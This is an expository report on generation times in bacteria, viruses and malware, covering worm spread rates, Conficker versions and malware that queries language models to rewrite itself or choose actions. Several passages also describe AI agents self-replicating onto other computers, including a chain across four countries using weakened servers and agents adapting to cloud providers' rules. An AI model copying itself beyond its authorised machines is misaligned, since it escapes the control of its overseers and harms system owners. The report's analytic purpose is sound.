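*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, can divide every 20 minutes in a warm, rich broth. At that rate, one cell would have about 5 × 10²¹ descendants after a day, with a total mass of nearly 5,000 tonnes, so no population keeps it up for long. In nature, food runs out, immune systems kill many of the cells, and others stop dividing. The average time between divisions is therefore usually longer than in the laboratory, about 50 times longer in some species. Agents' generation times were similarly longer on machines they had to find themselves than on machines researchers had prepared.

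### Estimating divisions from mutations

Researchers can rarely watch bacteria divide inside an animal. Gibson, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild*, used mutations as a clock instead. Their method needs two rates. One is $u_y$, the number of mutations per DNA letter that a species accumulates in a year in nature, which researchers get by comparing samples collected at different times. The other is $u_g$, the number of mutations per letter in each generation, which they measure in laboratory lines whose divisions they can count. Dividing $u_y$ by $u_g$ gives the number of generations per year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the doubling time in hours is

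$$T = 8760 \times \frac{u_g}{u_y}$$

For *E. coli*, $u_y$ is $1.44 \times 10^{-7}$ and $u_g$ is $2.54 \times 10^{-10}$. Dividing $u_y$ by $u_g$ gives about 570 generations a year, or one every 15 hours.

Gibson and colleagues found both rates for only five species:

| Species | Doubling time in the laboratory | Estimate in nature (standard error) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Escherichia coli* | 20 minutes | 15 hours (7.7) | 45 |
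| *Salmonella enterica* | 30 minutes | 25 hours (7.9) | 50 |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | 24 minutes | 1.9 hours (1.0) | 4.7 |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 30 minutes | 2.3 hours (0.8) | 4.6 |
| *Vibrio cholerae* | 40 minutes | 1.1 hours (0.3) | 1.7 |

The estimate for *E. coli* is very uncertain, with two standard errors on either side spanning zero to 30 hours. Gibson and colleagues also included species for which only one of the two rates was known, to estimate how doubling times vary across bacteria. The median was 7 hours (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 14.2), compared with 3 hours in the laboratory. Under one of their assumptions, a tenth of species double in less than an hour in nature and about 4% take more than 100 hours.

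The method assumes that bacteria mutate as often per generation in nature as in the laboratory, but *The Evolution of Molecular Clocks* warns that this may not hold. Stress raises mutation rates, and some mutations arise between divisions, so slowly dividing bacteria in nature probably get more mutations per generation than well-fed ones. If so, their true doubling times are longer than the estimates. The method also does not account for natural selection removing some harmful mutations, which makes the clock appear to run slowly. Gibson and colleagues calculate that this makes their doubling times about 37% too long, which would bring *E. coli* down from 15 hours to 11. If selection also acts strongly on mutations that they treated as harmless, the estimates could be 2.7 times too long.

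Other methods support some of these figures. An estimate based on ribosomes, the cell structures that make proteins, put the generation time of *P. aeruginosa* in the lungs of a person with cystic fibrosis at 1.9 to 2.4 hours. The figure for *E. coli* is more doubtful, because *Enterobacterales plasmid sharing amongst human bloodstream infections, livestock, wastewater, and waterway niches* cites an estimate of 6 to 20 generations a day in the human gut, or one every 1.2 to 4 hours. Dormant periods may explain some of the difference, because the mutation method includes them in its average.

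*Rapid cell division of Staphylococcus aureus during colonization of the human nose* (Szafrańska, Junker and colleagues, 2019) compared two methods of estimating doubling time. With the team's own measured mutation rates, the mutation clock gave 73 minutes for one strain and 81 for another. A published mutation rate from a third strain gave 115 minutes. The second method relies on the fact that bacteria copy their circular chromosome from one starting point to the opposite side, so a population that is dividing quickly contains more DNA from near the starting point. The team swabbed the noses of 46 people, found enough *S. aureus* in ten of them, and compared the DNA with that of a laboratory culture growing at known speeds. The median doubling time was 3.4 hours, with a range of 2.2 to 6.9.

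The two estimates differ by a factor of two or three, but one is an average over many years and many people, while the other describes a single moment in ten noses. To give a growth rate, the DNA method requires knowing how long a cell takes to copy its DNA, which may vary with the environment (Fink and Manhart, 2023, *How do microbes grow in nature?*). By either method, *S. aureus* takes several times longer to divide in the nose than the 24 minutes it needs in culture.

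### Scarce food, killing and dormancy

Over a long period, births in a bacterial population must balance losses, as they do among agents that have filled all the computers they can reach. Fink and Manhart explain that the balance can be continuous, or short periods of growth can alternate with periods of decline. In the second case, the bacteria may divide quickly after a pulse of food and then hardly at all until the next one.

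Food is scarce in much of the body. In the nose, bacteria depend on what the host secretes, and the cells lining the airways remove glucose from the fluid on their surface. The same species can grow at very different speeds in different parts of the body. In a review in *mGem*, Roberts, Brown and colleagues (2026) report that *S. aureus* takes days to divide in mucus coughed up by people with cystic fibrosis, compared with hours in the nose. Researchers measured the mucus after it had been coughed up, so the bacteria may have been dividing at a different speed in the lungs. But they must be dividing there, because the infection persists even though patients keep coughing bacteria up.

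Immune killing affects a population's doubling time more directly than it affects the time between divisions. The difference can be seen in *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, which takes about a day to double even in good laboratory conditions. To count its divisions in mice, researchers gave it a plasmid that some daughter cells fail to inherit. *Molecular and microbiological methods for the identification of nonreplicating Mycobacterium tuberculosis* explains that dividing bacteria gradually lose the plasmid, while starved bacteria that have stopped dividing keep it. The share of cells without the plasmid therefore shows how much the bacteria have divided, even if their total number has not changed.

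In the first two weeks of infection in mice, *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* divided at a rate of 0.78 per day and died at a rate of 0.41 per day. Without deaths, the population would have doubled in 21 hours, but with them it took 45 hours, according to *A lung-on-chip model of early Mycobacterium tuberculosis infection*. The bacteria divided about as fast as they do in culture, but the mice killed about half as many as were produced.

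*Quantifying Limits on Replication, Death, and Quiescence of Mycobacterium tuberculosis in Mice* (McDaniel, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) reanalyzed the data for the following months. From day 26 onward, the division rate was only 0.13 to 0.17 per day, which would double the population every four to five days if no bacteria died. Bacteria died almost as fast as they divided, so the population took more than two months to double. Someone who only counted the bacteria could easily conclude that they had stopped dividing.

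Killing doesn't seem to explain why division slowed. The estimated death rate also fell after the first two weeks, even though the immune response was getting stronger, which puzzled McDaniel and colleagues. They suggest that the bacteria were running out of resources. Some bacteria may also have become dormant, but McDaniel and colleagues calculate that at least about 60% were still dividing on day 111. All of these rates depend on how often a dividing cell loses the plasmid. The study used the laboratory figure of 18%. If the figure were 5% in mice, the bacteria would be dividing 3.6 times as fast.

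Generation time can also change within days. In *Replication Rates of Mycobacterium tuberculosis in Human Macrophages*, the generation time of the bacteria inside human immune cells was 158 hours during the first week of a light infection and 38 hours during the second. The number of bacteria stayed about the same throughout because the immune cells killed more of them once division sped up.

Inside immune cells, most *Salmonella* bacteria multiply while a minority stop growing for long periods, according to *Intoxication of antibiotic persisters by host RNS inactivates their efflux machinery*. The dormant cells survive antibiotics that kill only growing cells. *Salmonella Persistence in Infection* attributes this dormancy to a combination of immune attack, lack of nutrients and limits on metabolism. An average generation time for such a population describes neither group well, and the cells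 that restart an infection after treatment may come from the dormant group, which has gone through fewer generations.

Some bacteria grow about as fast in nature as in the laboratory. *High-resolution metagenomic reconstruction of the freshwater spring bloom* estimates that two groups of lake bacteria double every 28 to 44 hours, after allowing for deaths. Related bacteria take about two days in culture. These species have small genomes and live on very dilute food, so a richer broth would probably not make them grow much faster. At the slow extreme, *Mycobacterium leprae*, which causes leprosy, takes 12 to 25 days to double in the feet of mice.

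### Lenski's experiment and the daily dilution

Food can determine the number of generations in the laboratory too. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started a long-term evolution experiment with 12 populations of *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a flask of fresh medium. The cells grow until they have used up the glucose and then wait until the next day, as *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes. To get back to its full size, the population has to grow a hundredfold. *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli* gives the resulting number of generations per day:

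$$\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$$

The population goes through 6.64 generations a day, or one every 3.6 hours on average, but the cells divide faster than that and then stop for the rest of the day. Even if each division took an hour, they would finish in less than 7 hours and be idle for the other 17. If they evolved to divide twice as fast, they would be idle for longer, and the number of generations a day would stay the same.

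*Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution* describes an experiment that varied the daily dilution of a bacterial culture while keeping the volume and food the same. Twofold dilution gave 1 generation a day, eightfold gave 3, hundredfold gave about 6.6, and thousandfold gave about 10. The average generation time thus ranged from 24 hours to about 2.4, even though the bacteria were the same.

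Lenski's populations had passed 66,000 generations when he described them in that essay. At 6.64 generations a day, 66,000 generations take about 27 years. They would take two and a half years for bacteria dividing every 20 minutes without a break, and 113 years for bacteria dividing every 15 hours.

Waiting also affects which mutations succeed. Fink and Manhart note that selection on a mutation is proportional to the number of generations over which it competes with the alternatives. A mutation that makes *E. coli* divide faster has an advantage in each of the day's 6.64 generations, while one that lets it start growing sooner after the transfer has an advantage only once a day. If the researchers diluted the cultures only twofold, there would be one generation a day, and starting early would matter much more relative to dividing fast.

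### Three clocks for viruses

A virus can reproduce only inside a cell, and many viruses also have to pass from one host to another. This gives them three clocks:

- the time from entering a cell to releasing new virus particles;
- the average time from one infected cell to the next within a host;
- the average time from one infected person to the next, which is the generation interval that epidemiologists use.

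T4, a bacteriophage (a virus that infects bacteria), bursts an *E. coli* cell about 25 minutes after infecting it in rich medium and releases a hundred or more new particles. Each new particle then has to drift into another bacterium. If this takes 4 minutes on average in a culture with 100 million bacteria per milliliter, it takes nearly 7 hours in water with 1 million per milliliter. The time from one infected cell to the next would rise from about half an hour to more than 7 hours, with no change in the virus. Poorly fed bacteria also take longer to produce new particles.

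Researchers learned HIV's generation time in patients from a drug trial. Before treatment, the amount of virus in a patient's blood stays roughly constant for long periods. This could mean that the body produces and destroys very little virus, or that it does both at equally high rates. A drug that blocks new infections can distinguish the two. The amount of virus will hardly fall if infected cells live for years, but it will drop quickly if they die within days, because no new infected cells replace them.

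Perelson, Neumann and colleagues (1996), in *HIV-1 dynamics in vivo*, analyzed virus levels in five patients who took a protease inhibitor, a drug that makes newly produced HIV particles non-infectious. According to *Mathematical Analysis of Viral Replication Dynamics and Antiviral Treatment Strategies*, the model they fitted to the measurements assumed that virus production and destruction had been in balance before treatment, and it allowed about 1.25 days for the drug to take effect. The amount of virus then fell steeply. From the shape of the decline, the team estimated that an infected cell lives for an average of 2.2 days while it produces virus, and that a particle lasts 0.3 days in the blood. The patients' bodies had been producing about 10 billion particles a day.

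They defined the generation time as the time from the release of a virus particle until the next cell it infects releases new ones, and estimated it at 2.6 days. The shortest possible cycle took about 1.2 days. *Insight into treatment of HIV infection from viral dynamics models* gives shorter lifetimes, of about a day for infected cells and an hour for particles, so the average cycle may be somewhat shorter than 2.6 days. The review also explains that the method is limited because the amount of virus eventually falls at a rate set by whichever lasts longer, the infected cells or the particles. A steep drop therefore shows that both are short-lived, but the shorter lifetime has to be estimated from the early part of the curve.

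In the laboratory study *Single-Cell and Single-Cycle Analysis of HIV-1 Replication*, a typical infected cell produced virus for only a few hours at the end of a 48-hour observation. Infected cells in patients also live for about 48 hours, so an immune response that killed them a few hours earlier could prevent most of their virus production. By contrast, an AI agent that starts copies at a constant rate would lose only a small share of them by stopping slightly sooner.

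The third clock is far slower for HIV, because an untreated person can infect others for years. If one person infects another three years after catching the virus, the virus has gone through about 420 generations of infected cells in that time.

Respiratory viruses pass between people much sooner. New particles of influenza and SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, start to leave a cell roughly 6 to 12 hours after the virus enters it. *Assessing changes in incubation period, serial interval, and generation time of SARS-CoV-2* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites average person-to-person times of 2 days for one type of influenza A and 2.9 days for the strain behind the 2009 pandemic. If each round of cell infection took 12 hours, the pandemic strain would go through about six rounds between one person and the next.

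For SARS-CoV-2, the person-to-person generation time depends on whether one uses the realized or the intrinsic time. Investigators observe the realized time in an actual outbreak. The intrinsic time is what they would observe if nobody changed their behavior and the virus never ran out of people to infect. Xu and colleagues combined the available studies for each variant.

| Variant | Realized time | Intrinsic time |
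|---|---|---|
| Original virus | 5.0 days | Not estimated |
| Alpha | 4.4 days | 5.9 days |
| Delta | 3.7 days | 5.7 days |
| Omicron BA.1 | 3.0 days | 6.8 days |

The realized times fell by 40% from the original virus to Omicron, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the generation time shortened as the virus evolved. The intrinsic times don't show this trend, but they come from only five estimates. Isolation can shorten the realized time without any change in the virus, because it prevents later infections. Household spread can also shorten it, because the virus soon runs out of people to infect. But Omicron may still have had a shorter generation time than earlier variants. *Intrinsic generation time of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant*, the Italian study behind the 6.8-day figure, cites research from Denmark and the UK that compared how fast Omicron and Delta spread and put Omicron's generation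 time at 50% to 80% of Delta's.

In the same Italian households, an average of only 2.4 days passed between the first symptoms of one person and the first symptoms of the person they infected. This interval is easier to measure than the generation time but differs from it, since about half of the infections happened before the first person had symptoms. The generation time used in a calculation affects the estimate of how many people each person infects. If cases grow at a rate of 0.2 per day and generation times follow an exponential distribution, a mean of 3.0 days implies that each person infects 1.6 others on average, while a mean of 6.8 days implies 2.4.

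### Matching the clock to the selection

At 20 minutes per division, *E. coli* would go through about 26,000 generations a year. At 15 hours, it goes through fewer than 600, so a forecast based on the laboratory figure would overestimate the pace of evolution by a factor of 45. For *S. aureus* in cystic fibrosis mucus, the factor would be 120 if the bacteria took two days to divide. Generation times in nature are only 1.7 times the laboratory figure for *V. cholerae* and about equal to it for the lake bacteria, so no single correction works for all species, and the pace has to be measured in the relevant environment.

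Even an accurately measured generation time can be the wrong one to use, because the right one depends on where variants compete. Suppose a patient takes a drug that HIV can evolve to resist. Resistant and non-resistant viruses compete for cells inside that patient, so the relevant generation time is the 2.6 days from cell to cell, or about 140 generations a year. If a mutation instead makes HIV pass more easily between people, the competition takes place at each transmission, and the relevant generation time may be years.

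Selection within a host can also conflict with selection between hosts. A mutation might help HIV infect more cells but make it harder to transmit. It would spread through the patient over hundreds of cell generations, and its disadvantage would appear only when the patient had a chance to infect someone else. For bacteria in a hospital, the right unit likewise depends on the process being studied. Cell divisions are the right unit when an antibiotic kills some cells in a patient and spares others, but when one strain replaces another across the wards, the relevant time is the average interval between one patient's infection and the next. During that interval, an *S. aureus* strain dividing every two hours could go through more than 80 divisions each week.

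## Malware: how fast it spreads and how fast new variants appear

Malware, or harmful software, includes the programs most like a self-copying agent, such as computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine over a network. In 2003, the worm Slammer doubled in number every 8.5 seconds. In 2026, one security company found an average of 522,000 new malicious files a day. Slammer's doubling time measures only copying, although people sometimes cite both figures as evidence of how fast malware evolves. Every machine Slammer infected received the same few hundred bytes. The daily count does measure some change, but most of the new files probably behave just like older ones.

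### How fast worms have spread

Slammer, Code Red and Mirai all looked for new machines by trying internet addresses at random. Such a worm grows exponentially at first, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues explain in *Inside the Slammer Worm*. If infected machines rarely stop during this phase, the birth rate $b$ equals the growth rate, and each machine infects another after an average of

$$\frac{1}{b} = \frac{\text{doubling time}}{\ln 2}$$

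This is about 1.44 times the doubling time.

| Worm | Doubling time | Average time per new infection | Machines infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds | At least 75,000 |
| Code Red, 2001 | 37 minutes | 53 minutes | 359,000 |
| Mirai, 2016 | 76 minutes | 1.8 hours | 600,000 at its peak |

The birth rate depends on how many addresses a machine tries per second, $s$, and how many vulnerable machines there are, $V$. The internet of the time had $2^{32}$ possible addresses, or about 4.3 billion, so

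$$b = \frac{sV}{2^{32}}$$

With 75,000 vulnerable machines, one address in about 57,000 leads to a new victim. To find one every 12 seconds, an infected machine had to try about 4,700 addresses per second. (If more machines were vulnerable, it could have tried fewer.)

Slammer was this fast because it sent a complete copy of itself to each address without waiting for a reply. Moore, Paxson and colleagues explain in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), and in their announcement of that analysis, that its only limits were the processor and the network connection. Stuart Staniford, one of the researchers, told ScienceBlog that a machine with a 1 Mbit/s connection could send 300 copies per second, and one with 100 Mbit/s could send 30,000. By the formula, the slower machine would infect another about every 3 minutes and the faster one every 2 seconds. Victims did not inherit the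 connection of the machine that infected them, so well-connected machines sped up the whole outbreak without producing a faster strain.

After about three minutes, the infected machines were together scanning 55 million addresses per second. This traffic used up the capacity of many networks, which slowed the worm's growth. The worm still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, before people could respond.

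Code Red had nearly five times as many vulnerable machines to find, yet it took about 260 times as long to double. Its copies had to wait for a reply from each address before sending the worm, and most addresses never replied. The same formula implies that each infected machine tried fewer than 4 addresses per second. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reports that the worm still infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours.

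Mirai infected small devices with slow processors and connections, such as cameras and home routers, whose owners had never changed the factory password. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* puts its early doubling time at 76 minutes, and it infected over 65,000 devices on its first day. At that doubling time, it would have passed 600,000 about four hours later. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reports that Mirai peaked at 600,000 devices in November, almost four months after it started. It was running out of devices it could enter, and restarting an infected device removed the program.

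A self-copying agent that carries its own weights can't copy itself as fast as Slammer did. Slammer was about 400 bytes, including the addressing information, while a 54 GB model is more than 100 million times larger. A 1 Mbit/s connection that sent 300 copies of Slammer per second would need five days to send the model once.

Fast spreading doesn't produce many generations either. A population growing without deaths multiplies by $e$, or about 2.7, in each generation. A typical machine infected by Slammer was therefore about 11 infections away from the first one, since $\ln 75{,}000 \approx 11$. For Code Red the figure is about 13, although its outbreak took hours and Slammer's took minutes. A lineage of agents that filled 75,000 computers would also go through about 11 generations, whether it took a week or a year. It would go through many more only if agents stopped and others took over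 their machines.

### How often malware gains new abilities

The version of Code Red that infected 359,000 computers was a revision of a slower worm. WordDisk's *Code Red worm* dates the first release to July 13, 2001. Every copy of that version went through the same list of addresses, so the copies mostly tried machines that others had already tried. On July 19, six days later, a version appeared with a small change that made each copy try its own random addresses, which let the worm spread worldwide in less than a day.

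Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, has a longer version history. Microsoft distinguished five versions:

| Version | First seen | Days since the previous version | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | November 21, 2008 | – | – |
| B | December 29, 2008 | 38 | Could also spread by removable drives |
| C | February 20, 2009 | 53 | New way to receive updates |
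| D | March 4, 2009 | 12 | Infected machines could update one another, but the worm no longer spread |
| E | April 7, 2009 | 34 | Spread again and installed other malware |

The average gap between Conficker versions was 34 days. Version D updated copies of Conficker already on machines, so it changed existing individuals without adding new ones. If selection had acted only through the number of new infections, version D would have failed. Its developers evidently valued keeping control of the machines they had more than gaining new ones.

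Mirai's developer published its source code at the end of September 2016, which let other people make their own versions. About eight weeks later, a version that could infect another type of home router was spreading, and the number of infected devices peaked. Mirai had infected its first 65,000 devices in less than a day, but further large growth depended on somebody writing code that could infect devices in a new way.

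Variation in all three families was directed. Developers chose the changes and could watch how one version did before they wrote the next. The gaps between versions range from six days to about two months. Typical gaps for malware may well be longer, because researchers have studied the most successful families most closely, and many others probably disappear without ever gaining a new ability.

### Why there are half a million new files a day

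The daily counts are much larger. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* gives an average of 500,000 malicious files a day for the year to October 2025, up 7% on the year before. CNews' *Решения «Лаборатории Касперского» ежедневно обнаруживают 522 тыс. новых вредоносных файлов* (2026) gives the company's average for 2026 as 522,000 a day, or six per second.

The testing institute AV-TEST counts unwanted programs that aren't strictly malicious along with malware. AV-TEST (2019) reported 376,639 new samples a day in 2018. Its statistics page, *Malware*, now gives over 450,000 a day, but AV-TEST gave the same figure in July 2022, so it's a rough long-term level and not a recent measurement.

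These counts are so high largely because of polymorphism. A polymorphic program is automatically re-encoded as it spreads, so each copy's file looks different even though the program does the same thing when it runs. Security companies usually tell files apart by a fingerprint calculated from all of a file's bytes, so changing a single byte changes the fingerprint. One malware family can therefore produce thousands of "new" files a day without gaining any new ability.

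Suppose 100 families each produce 5,000 re-encoded files a day, and each family gains a new function once a month. Together they produce 500,000 new files a day but only about 3.3 new functions. Counting every file as an evolutionary step would overestimate the pace of functional change by a factor of 150,000.

Genes can also differ without producing different proteins. A cell reads DNA three letters at a time, and each triplet specifies one building block of a protein. The triplets GAA and GAG specify the same one, so a mutation from one to the other leaves the protein unchanged. More than 10¹⁰⁰ different DNA sequences could encode a typical protein of 300 building blocks. Counting distinct sequences would therefore be a poor way to estimate how many different proteins had evolved, and counting distinct malware files has the same problem.

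Re-encoding can help malware last longer, whereas a mutation that leaves a protein unchanged usually makes little difference to survival, so the comparison isn't exact. In that respect, polymorphic malware is more like the parasite that causes sleeping sickness, which repeatedly replaces the protein coat that the immune system recognizes. But a new coat gives the parasite no new abilities, and the next change discards it. Re-encoded files don't build on one another either, so a malware family can produce a million of them without gaining any abilities.

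The counts can also miss real changes. They exclude undetected malware, and a program that downloads an extra function after it starts may gain an ability without adding a new version of its original file. AV-TEST adds that many samples are active only briefly and few pose a lasting threat. Security companies can use the counts to plan how many files they have to process, but the counts can't show how fast malware is adapting.

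### Malware that asks a language model for code

A language model could in principle do more than re-encode a file, since it can write new functions. In June 2025, researchers at Google found an experimental program, PROMPTFLUX, that prompted the company's Gemini model for new code. One version requested a rewrite of its entire source code every hour. The request, described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), was meant to change only the program's appearance. The new version had to keep the original decoy (a harmless-looking installer that disguises what PROMPTFLUX is doing), the key for contacting Gemini and the instructions for the next rewrite.

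At one rewrite an hour, PROMPTFLUX would go through 8,760 versions a year without gaining a function. It may not have completed even one cycle on its own. In samples Google examined, the function for replacing the old code was switched off, and the program showed no ability to break into a device or network. The new versions that appeared came from its developer, whom Google's researchers saw uploading them to a malware-scanning service, as Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports.

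Unlike ordinary re-encoding, rewriting by a language model can introduce mistakes. Each rewrite starts from the previous one, so an error would be inherited. If 95% of rewrites worked and each new version replaced the last, 29% of lineages would survive a day of hourly rewrites. If 99% worked, 79% would survive. A few errors might change the program's behavior without breaking it. Those would be real mutations, but nobody has reported a useful one.

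Other malware from 2025 and 2026 uses a model while it runs but doesn't rewrite itself:

| Malware | What the model supplies | Does the malware's own code change? |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | A rewritten version of the program | Yes, but its function is meant to stay the same |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands for collecting information and documents | No |
| HONESTCUE | Code that downloads and starts another program | No |
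| PROMPTSPY | Choices of where to tap on a phone's screen | No |

PROMPTSTEAL was the first of these programs that Google saw in a live operation, when a group backed by the Russian government used it against Ukraine. It sends fixed requests to an open model and runs whatever commands come back. The commands can differ between two infected computers, but the program doesn't store them, so a copy would not inherit them and the differences don't count as evolution.

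Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found small changes from one HONESTCUE sample to the next and attributed them to one developer or a small group. Its May 2026 edition describes PROMPTSPY, which sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini and carries out the action the model picks. It also covers two programs that contain large amounts of model-written filler. One, LONGSTREAM, checks 32 times whether the computer uses daylight saving time, which is irrelevant to its task. The filler makes the file longer and different without changing the program's purpose.

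More recent malware lets models make more decisions. CLOSEDQUORUM consults four models before choosing its next action and can keep running if one of them is unavailable, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). This makes its behavior more flexible, but the malware would be evolving only if it kept what worked and passed it on to its copies.

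McBroom (2026), writing for the security company Palo Alto Networks in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, says existing tools that judge programs by their behavior can stop AI-written code. Security companies have a commercial interest in making such claims, but there is good reason to believe this one when malware rewrites its code without changing its behavior, because the tools still have the same behavior to recognize.

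Language models may have a larger effect by helping people write new versions sooner. Google's May report found that AI coding had accelerated malware development. By September, hackers were also giving agents multi-step work, according to Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals*. If a new function takes days to write instead of weeks, gaps between versions, such as Conficker's 34 days, should shrink, although developers would still need time to find out whether it worked.

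### Which figures to compare with an agent's

The malware figure to compare with an agent's copy interval is the average time per new infection, which was 12 seconds for Slammer, 53 minutes for Code Red and 1.8 hours for Mirai. Code Red's figure includes the search for a vulnerable machine and all the failed attempts, so its similarity to the 54 minutes per copy in the chain of agents across four countries is misleading. Those agents had the addresses of weakened servers, and the chain includes only successful copies. The agents in the Toronto network, which had to choose their own targets, took about 100 hours per copy, more than 100 times as long as Code Red.

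The best available comparison for the selection cycle is the time between versions with new functions, which was six days for Code Red and averaged 34 days for Conficker. The match is imperfect because a release date shows when a change appeared, but the cycle ends only when the change has affected what gets copied. For Code Red, that took less than another day because the new version spread so much faster than the old one. A change that only helps a worm stay on a machine longer could take months to have that effect.

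The number of new files per day corresponds to neither interval. PROMPTFLUX's hourly rewrite corresponds to the time an agent takes to edit its prompt, before any testing. A forecaster who used that hour as the selection cycle, when functional changes came every 34 days, would overestimate the speed of adaptation by a factor of about 800.

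## Evolutionary rates per generation and per unit of time

The malware figures are all rates per day or per month. Biologists often start from a rate per generation instead, because many heritable changes arise when an organism reproduces. As with the breeders' formula, dividing by the generation time turns it into a rate per unit of time:

$$\text{rate per year} = \text{rate per generation} \times \text{generations per year} = \frac{\text{rate per generation}}{\text{generation time in years}}$$

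A species that gets 10 new mutations per generation gets 20 a year if a generation lasts six months, but only one every two years if it lasts 20 years.

A rate per generation suits questions about the copying process, such as how much offspring differ from their parents, but a rate per day or per year is more useful when there is a deadline. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether bacteria will become resistant before a new drug arrives would need to convert an estimate in generations into months.

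### Do short-lived species evolve faster?

If all species had the same mutation rate per generation, those with short generations would get more mutations per year and should evolve faster. Biologists call this the generation-time effect. Lewin and Eyre-Walker (2025), in *Estimates of the Mutation Rate per Year*, tested whether species with shorter generations do get more mutations per year, using measured mutation rates for 133 species of animals, plants, fungi and protists. The yearly mutation rate was about 39% lower for each doubling of generation time.

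That figure lies between two simple cases. Doubling the generation time would halve the yearly rate if every mutation arose at reproduction, and would leave it unchanged if mutations built up steadily with time. The figure is closer to the first case, probably because many mutations arise early in an organism's development, however long it lives. In mice, for example, 24% of inherited mutations arise during the first three cell divisions.

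Some of the relationship could be an artifact, because Lewin and Eyre-Walker calculated the yearly rates by dividing by generation time. Overestimating a generation time therefore makes the yearly rate too low. But they found that the errors in generation time would have to vary about twice as much as the true generation times to produce the whole effect, which is hardly plausible.

*Genome-scale rates of evolutionary change in bacteria* describes the rate of evolution as the product of mutations per replication, replications per unit of time, and the chance that a mutation spreads through the whole population. Generation time directly affects only the number of replications per unit of time. A higher mutation rate doesn't guarantee faster evolution, because most new mutations soon disappear.

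Evidence from mammals mostly fits the idea that species with shorter generations accumulate genetic changes faster per unit of time. *Comparative analysis of protein coding sequences* found that synonymous changes, which leave the protein unchanged, accumulate almost three times as fast in rodents as in other mammals. Pigs, whose generation time lies between those of mice and humans, have an intermediate rate. *Correlates of substitution rate variation in mammalian protein-coding sequences* (Welch, Bininda-Emonds and Bromham, 2008) also found slower synonymous change in species with longer generations, but only in the DNA of the cell nucleus. In mitochondria, which have their own small genome, lifespan was the best predictor. Even the result for the nucleus is hard to interpret, because it rests on 13 comparisons and mammals with short generations also tend to be small and have many young.

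The evidence for bacteria conflicts. In *A generation-time effect on the rate of molecular evolution in bacteria*, Weller and Wu (2015) compared bacteria that can form spores with relatives that have lost this ability. Spores don't divide and can stay dormant for very long periods, so spore-forming species should have longer generations on average, though the study did not measure generation times. The spore-forming species evolved more slowly, but an earlier study with fewer genomes had found no difference.

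Gibson and Eyre-Walker (2019), in *Investigating Evolutionary Rate Variation in Bacteria*, found no significant relationship between measured doubling times and the yearly rate at which mutations accumulated, which varied more than 3,700-fold among their 34 species. But the doubling times were measured in the laboratory, and those can be far from the times in nature, as they are for *E. coli*. The estimates of doubling times in nature by Gibson and colleagues can't test the relationship either, because they were calculated from the yearly rate and the mutation rate per generation. This calculation gives a species with a high yearly rate a short doubling time, whether or not the two are related in nature.

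The same circularity affects the best evidence on viruses. *Cell Tropism Predicts Long-term Nucleotide Substitution Rates of Mammalian RNA Viruses* (Hicks and Duffy, 2014) compared 118 evolutionary rates from 51 species. The fastest-evolving viruses infected epithelial cells, which line the gut and airways and divide often, and the slowest infected nerve cells, which hardly divide. Hicks and Duffy think that viruses replicate faster in cells that divide often, and they estimated generation times of under 40 hours for influenza and polio viruses and over 200 hours for hepatitis C. But they calculated these times from the evolutionary rates they wanted to explain, so generation time remains a plausible explanation for the strong link between cell type and rate, not an established one.

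### Why neutral and selected changes can follow different clocks

For a mutation that makes no difference to survival, the arithmetic is short. Suppose a population contains $N$ copies of a gene, and each has a chance $\mu$ of mutating in a generation. The population then gets $N\mu$ new mutations per generation. Each has a chance of $1/N$ of eventually spreading to every copy by luck, so the rate of change is

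$$N\mu \times \frac{1}{N} = \mu \text{ per generation}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\mu}{T} \text{ per year}$$

where $T$ is the generation time in years. Population size cancels out, and neutral changes follow the generation clock.

Unlike neutral mutations, slightly harmful ones accumulate at a rate that depends on population size. They can spread by luck in a small population, but selection removes nearly all of them in a large one. Species with short generations often have large populations, so they get more of these mutations per year but keep a smaller share. Suppose two species have the same mutation rate per generation, but one has a generation time of 1 year and the other 10 years. The first accumulates neutral changes ten times as fast. If its larger population makes a slightly harmful mutation one-tenth as likely to spread, both species accumulate slightly harmful mutations at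 the same rate per year.

Ohta (1972), in *Evolutionary rate of cistrons and DNA divergence*, used this idea to explain why, in fruit flies and mammals, the DNA as a whole had changed less relative to the genes in species with longer generations. Ohta proposed that most changes in proteins are very slightly harmful on average, while most other changes in DNA are neutral. This proposal became known as the nearly neutral theory.

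Later evidence is mixed. In the comparison of humans, mice and pigs, protein-changing mutations were most common relative to synonymous ones in humans and least common in mice, as the theory predicts. But Welch and colleagues found that as generation time increased, the rates of both kinds of change fell by nearly the same amount, although the result for protein-changing mutations was not statistically significant.

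The rate of helpful changes can also depend on how often the environment changes, because a population may have to wait for something to adapt to. If hospitals introduce a new antibiotic every ten years, a bacterium that divides twice as often won't become resistant to twice as many antibiotics. Similarly, a lineage of agents whose main problem is a cloud provider's rules might adapt within days of each rule change and then improve very little until the next one.

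### Darwins and haldanes

Mutations are easy to count, but people often want to know how fast a visible trait changes, such as body size. Biologists use two units for this. The darwin measures proportional change per million years:

$$\text{darwins} = \frac{\ln x_2 - \ln x_1}{\Delta t}$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the average values of the trait at the start and end, and $\Delta t$ is the time between them in millions of years. The haldane measures change per generation, in standard deviations:

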